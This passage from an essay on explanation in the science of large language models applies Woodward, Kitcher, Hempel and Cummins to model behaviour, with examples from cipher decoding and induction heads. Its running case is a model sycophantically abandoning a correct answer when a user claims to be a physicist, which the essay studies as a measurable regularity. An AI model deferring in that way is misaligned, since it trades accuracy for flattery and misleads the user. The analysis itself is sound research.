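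A complete mechanistic explanation of the network, of the kind Ayonrinde and Jaburi define, would explain why the model had a 0.6 probability of giving way on the physicist's prompt. But it would not explain why the model gave way on this run, and neither does the statistical regularity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a related point that when a system combines several models or uses one repeatedly, its behaviour may not be clear from any single network. They also warn that a very detailed account may be hard to translate into more general terms, just as physicists don't know in general whether they can derive the laws of thermodynamics from those of particle physics.

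### Regularities that survive intervention

James Woodward holds that a generalisation explains if it describes how one thing would change if someone intervened on another, and continues to hold under at least some interventions of that kind. This account makes sense of why "the sun heated the air inside" is a good explanation of a balloon expanding on a warm windowsill, even though it leaves out the molecules. The generalisation doesn't have to be a law or hold everywhere. The rule that a spring stretches in proportion to the weight hanging from it fails when the weight is heavy enough to deform the spring, but below that point it explains why a heavier weight stretches the spring further.

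This test excludes the barometer, since moving its needle by hand doesn't change the weather. It also excludes explaining a flagpole's height by the length of its shadow, because one can shorten the shadow with a lamp without shortening the pole. In the confounded version of the expertise example, inserting the claim at random makes no difference to the answers, so the regularity doesn't explain them.

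Woodward's account also applies to individual answers, as long as someone intervenes on the prompt in question. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, explained Gemma's mistake about random numbers in Woodward's sense by renaming two parameters in a script, without any information about the model's internals. By the same standard, a rule that held for physicists, chemists and historians, and for many ways of claiming expertise, would explain more than a rule about the words "I am a physicist", because it would let us answer more questions about what the model would have done with other prompts.

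Erasmus and colleagues agree that this approach may be useful, but they object that Woodward wants explanations to be "deeper or more satisfying", which they think has no bearing on whether something is an explanation. But Woodward's central condition concerns a fact about the model rather than a preference. An explanation must show whether the model would have kept its answer more often without the claim, and Hempel's schemas don't require this.

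Supporters of mechanistic explanation can accept all this and still want to know why the answer depends on the claim, but they use the same kind of evidence to find out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, for instance, count a pattern of numbers inside a model as representing a property only if, among other things, removing the information about that property makes the model do worse at its task. Woodward's test therefore applies inside the model as well as to its prompts.

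### Many answers from few principles

Philip Kitcher holds that the best explanations account for many different phenomena with a few principles. Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, sets out this view in reply to Erasmus and colleagues. The view's basic unit is the argument pattern, which consists of sentences with blanks, instructions for filling the blanks, and a note of which sentences are premises and which are conclusions. Newton's mechanics supplies such a pattern, which can be filled in with masses, positions and velocities to derive the motion of a planet, a cannonball or the tides.

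A set of patterns explains well if it is small, leads to many kinds of conclusion, and strictly limits what can fill its blanks. The limits are necessary because a very loose pattern would fit anything. Kitcher's example of a loose pattern is the Aristotelian syllogism, whose blanks accept any name or predicate.

Prasetya argues that a list of weights fails Kitcher's standard for explanation. The mammogram classifier applies only to images of breast tissue, and deriving its outputs takes a huge number of premises. A language model applies to a wider range of inputs, since it accepts almost any text, but it has billions of weights. Kitcher's standard therefore favours a short behavioural regularity over the weights, whereas Erasmus and colleagues use the weights to explain the outputs.

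The regularity about experts does only moderately well. Its pattern could look like this:

```
The model has correctly answered a question about field F.
The user claims expertise in F and objects.
-----------------------------------------------------------
The model abandons its answer with probability r.
```

The pattern is strict, because F must be a field of knowledge and r a measured rate, but it leads to only one kind of conclusion. "The model is sycophantic" applies more widely but puts almost no restrictions on what counts as an instance. Smolin and Wilder's formula is closer to what Kitcher had in mind, because it covers several subjects and framings with only two parameters for each model and one number for each case.

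A pattern can also include answers that have different causes. For instance, Nadaf disagrees with Li and colleagues about whether misaligned models share an internal direction, so the answers that people call misaligned may not all have the same cause.

### A regularity derived from training

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) predicted a regularity from how language models are trained. They reasoned that a model trained to predict the next token in ordinary text should do better when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks where that probability ought to make no difference.

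One of their tasks was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of three, A becomes D. Decoding and encoding are equally mechanical, but decoding usually produces English while encoding produces gibberish. Holtzman and Tan (2025) recount in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* that the model could decode text in such a cipher but had trouble encoding it. GPT-4 also decoded more accurately when the decoded text was a probable sentence (51% correct) than when it was an improbable one (13%).

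Bayes' rule shows why one might expect this from a system that is unsure of the individual letters:

P(word | code) ∝ P(code | word) × P(word)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coded letters favour an unusual word over a familiar one by 5 to 1, but the familiar word is 20 times as probable in that sentence. Combined, the odds favour the familiar word by 4 to 1, even though it is wrong.

When McCoy and colleagues tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in 2024, it was much more accurate than earlier models but still did better on probable text. Newer models may no longer show this effect on such a simple task.

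The derivation answers part of Cummins's objection, because the regularity is no longer an unexplained effect. A single principle about training also covers several other tasks, as Kitcher would want. But the derivation doesn't describe the steps by which GPT-4 decodes a message, and it only partly explains any one mistake. Out of 100 improbable sentences, GPT-4 would get 87 wrong. At the error rate for probable sentences, it would still get 49 wrong, so improbability may have played no part in many of the 87 mistakes.

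A similar derivation for deference to experts might start from people's tendency in ordinary text to concede when an expert corrects them, or from human raters' preference for agreeable answers. To count as an explanation, either derivation would first have to predict something new about when the model defers.

### Establishing what models do before asking why

Researchers can't look for the mechanism behind a behaviour until they know the behaviour exists. Holtzman and colleagues support this point with the history of research on copying. In 2019, Al-Rfou and colleagues noticed that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, were good at repeating new names from earlier in a text. Other researchers then looked for the parts responsible and found attention heads that copy tokens. Studying these heads led them to induction heads, which continue a pattern that has already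 appeared in the text.

Suppose a story has introduced someone called Kowalczyk, and the model processes this name as two tokens, "Kowal" and "czyk". When "Kowal" appears again, the model can complete the name as follows:

1. Earlier, at the position of "czyk", an attention head in a lower layer recorded that the previous token was "Kowal".
2. At the new "Kowal", an induction head in a higher layer searches for a position with that record.
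3. It finds "czyk" and raises the probability that "czyk" comes next.

Induction heads can also match patterns that are similar but not identical. According to Holtzman and colleagues, these heads seem to be responsible for much of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

This history supports both sides. The regularity "transformers copy names from the context" came first, and without it nobody would have known what to look for. But it served as the thing to be explained, which is the role Cummins assigns to psychological laws. The three steps explain how a model can complete a name that wasn't in its training data, which the regularity doesn't explain.

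Starting from internal evidence alone has its own risks. Holtzman and colleagues mention that the embeddings of large language models tend to point in similar directions. Several groups treated this as a defect and tried to correct it, but later work suggested that it might be harmless or even helpful. Internal findings can also become obsolete. Methods developed for recurrent networks, such as visualising their gates, do not work on transformers, which have no such gates. In contrast, researchers can give the same prompts to language models of any design.

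Holtzman and Tan describe careful prompting as a behavioural science in its own right. They believe it has revealed abilities nobody expected, while mechanistic interpretability has so far largely confirmed hypotheses researchers already had. That generalisation is disputable, and the units in CLIP are at least a partial exception. But their basic argument is sound, because an experimenter who changes one thing in a prompt and measures the result is studying causes, even if she never looks inside the model.

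### Predicting, rationalising and explaining

The deference to experts may be real and still enter an account of the physicist's reply only because someone, having seen the reply, looked for a regularity to fit it. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, separates three achievements that are easy to confuse in such cases. (This is not the Wang who measured the noise in evaluations.) The paper is about language models that account for human decisions, but the distinction applies just as well to people who account for a model's answers:

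- Predicting a decision requires only that the predictions come true.
- Rationalising it requires a plausible reason that fits the outcome.
- Explaining it requires evidence that the reason has to do with what actually produced the decision.

A system could predict an answer and give a convincing account of it without explaining it. Wang imagines a predictor followed by a narrator, which takes the predicted choice and attaches a convincing story to it. A test that this combination would pass can't show that an account explains the choice. In the physicist case, the narrator could say that the model defers to experts. If the model had kept its answer, the narrator could have said that it values accuracy. Running the prompt again without the claim is a better test, because a story that fits the original reply may still wrongly predict the new one.

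Wang also asks for a precise statement of what an account is meant to explain. "The model used the claim of expertise" is about information, and one can test it by removing that claim from the input. This test does not establish that "the model still represented the right answer but suppressed it", which is about a process and requires internal evidence, nor would establishing the second statement establish the first.

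Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, sees a closer connection between prediction and explanation than Cummins does. Li argues that nobody can verify an explanation that doesn't help with prediction, and that it remains a story that fits the observed data. The paper concerns models that predict outcomes such as a customer's departure, and it judges explanations by how well they match the relationships in the data. It also proves that any simplified explanation with a weak spot will fail if enough inputs fall there. Suppose an explanation's average loss (a measure of its errors) is within ε of the true model's, but on one group of inputs it is worse by δ. If a fraction λ of the inputs is replaced by inputs from that group, the explanation's loss exceeds the true model's by at least

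λδ − ε

With δ = 0.4, ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.25, the excess is at least 0.09. The regularity "it defers to experts" could fail in this way if many more users started writing "I teach physics".

Li's demand is compatible with Cummins's example of the falling leaf. Physicists can't predict the leaf's path, but they trust their explanation of it because the same mechanics makes correct predictions about simpler objects. Likewise, an explanation of the model's apology need not have predicted the apology, but it must predict something, such as the result of deleting the claim or of changing some internal numbers.

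### Which question each explanation answers

*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* sorts explanations in this field by the level of organisation they refer to, the kind of analysis they use, the period they cover and how widely they generalise. When the user asks "why", he does not specify any of these. He may want to know what in his message made the difference, while an engineer who reads the same conversation may want to know which part of the network to change or what to look for in the training data.

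| Why-question about the reply | Kind of explanation | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Why was this reply to be expected? | Covering-law | The rate at which the model gives way in conversations of this kind |
| Why did it give way here, when it might have kept its answer with a different prompt? | Causal | A comparison of this prompt with and without the claim |
| Why do this reply and many others follow the same pattern? | Unificationist | A few strict principles from which all of them can be derived |
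| Why did this prompt give an apology the probability it had? | Mechanistic | The internal steps from the user's message to the token probabilities |
| Why does the model have this tendency in the first place? | Derivation from training | The training objective or data that would produce it |
| Why did this run end in an apology when another run might not have? | Deduction from the full computation | The weights, the prompt, the software and the random numbers |
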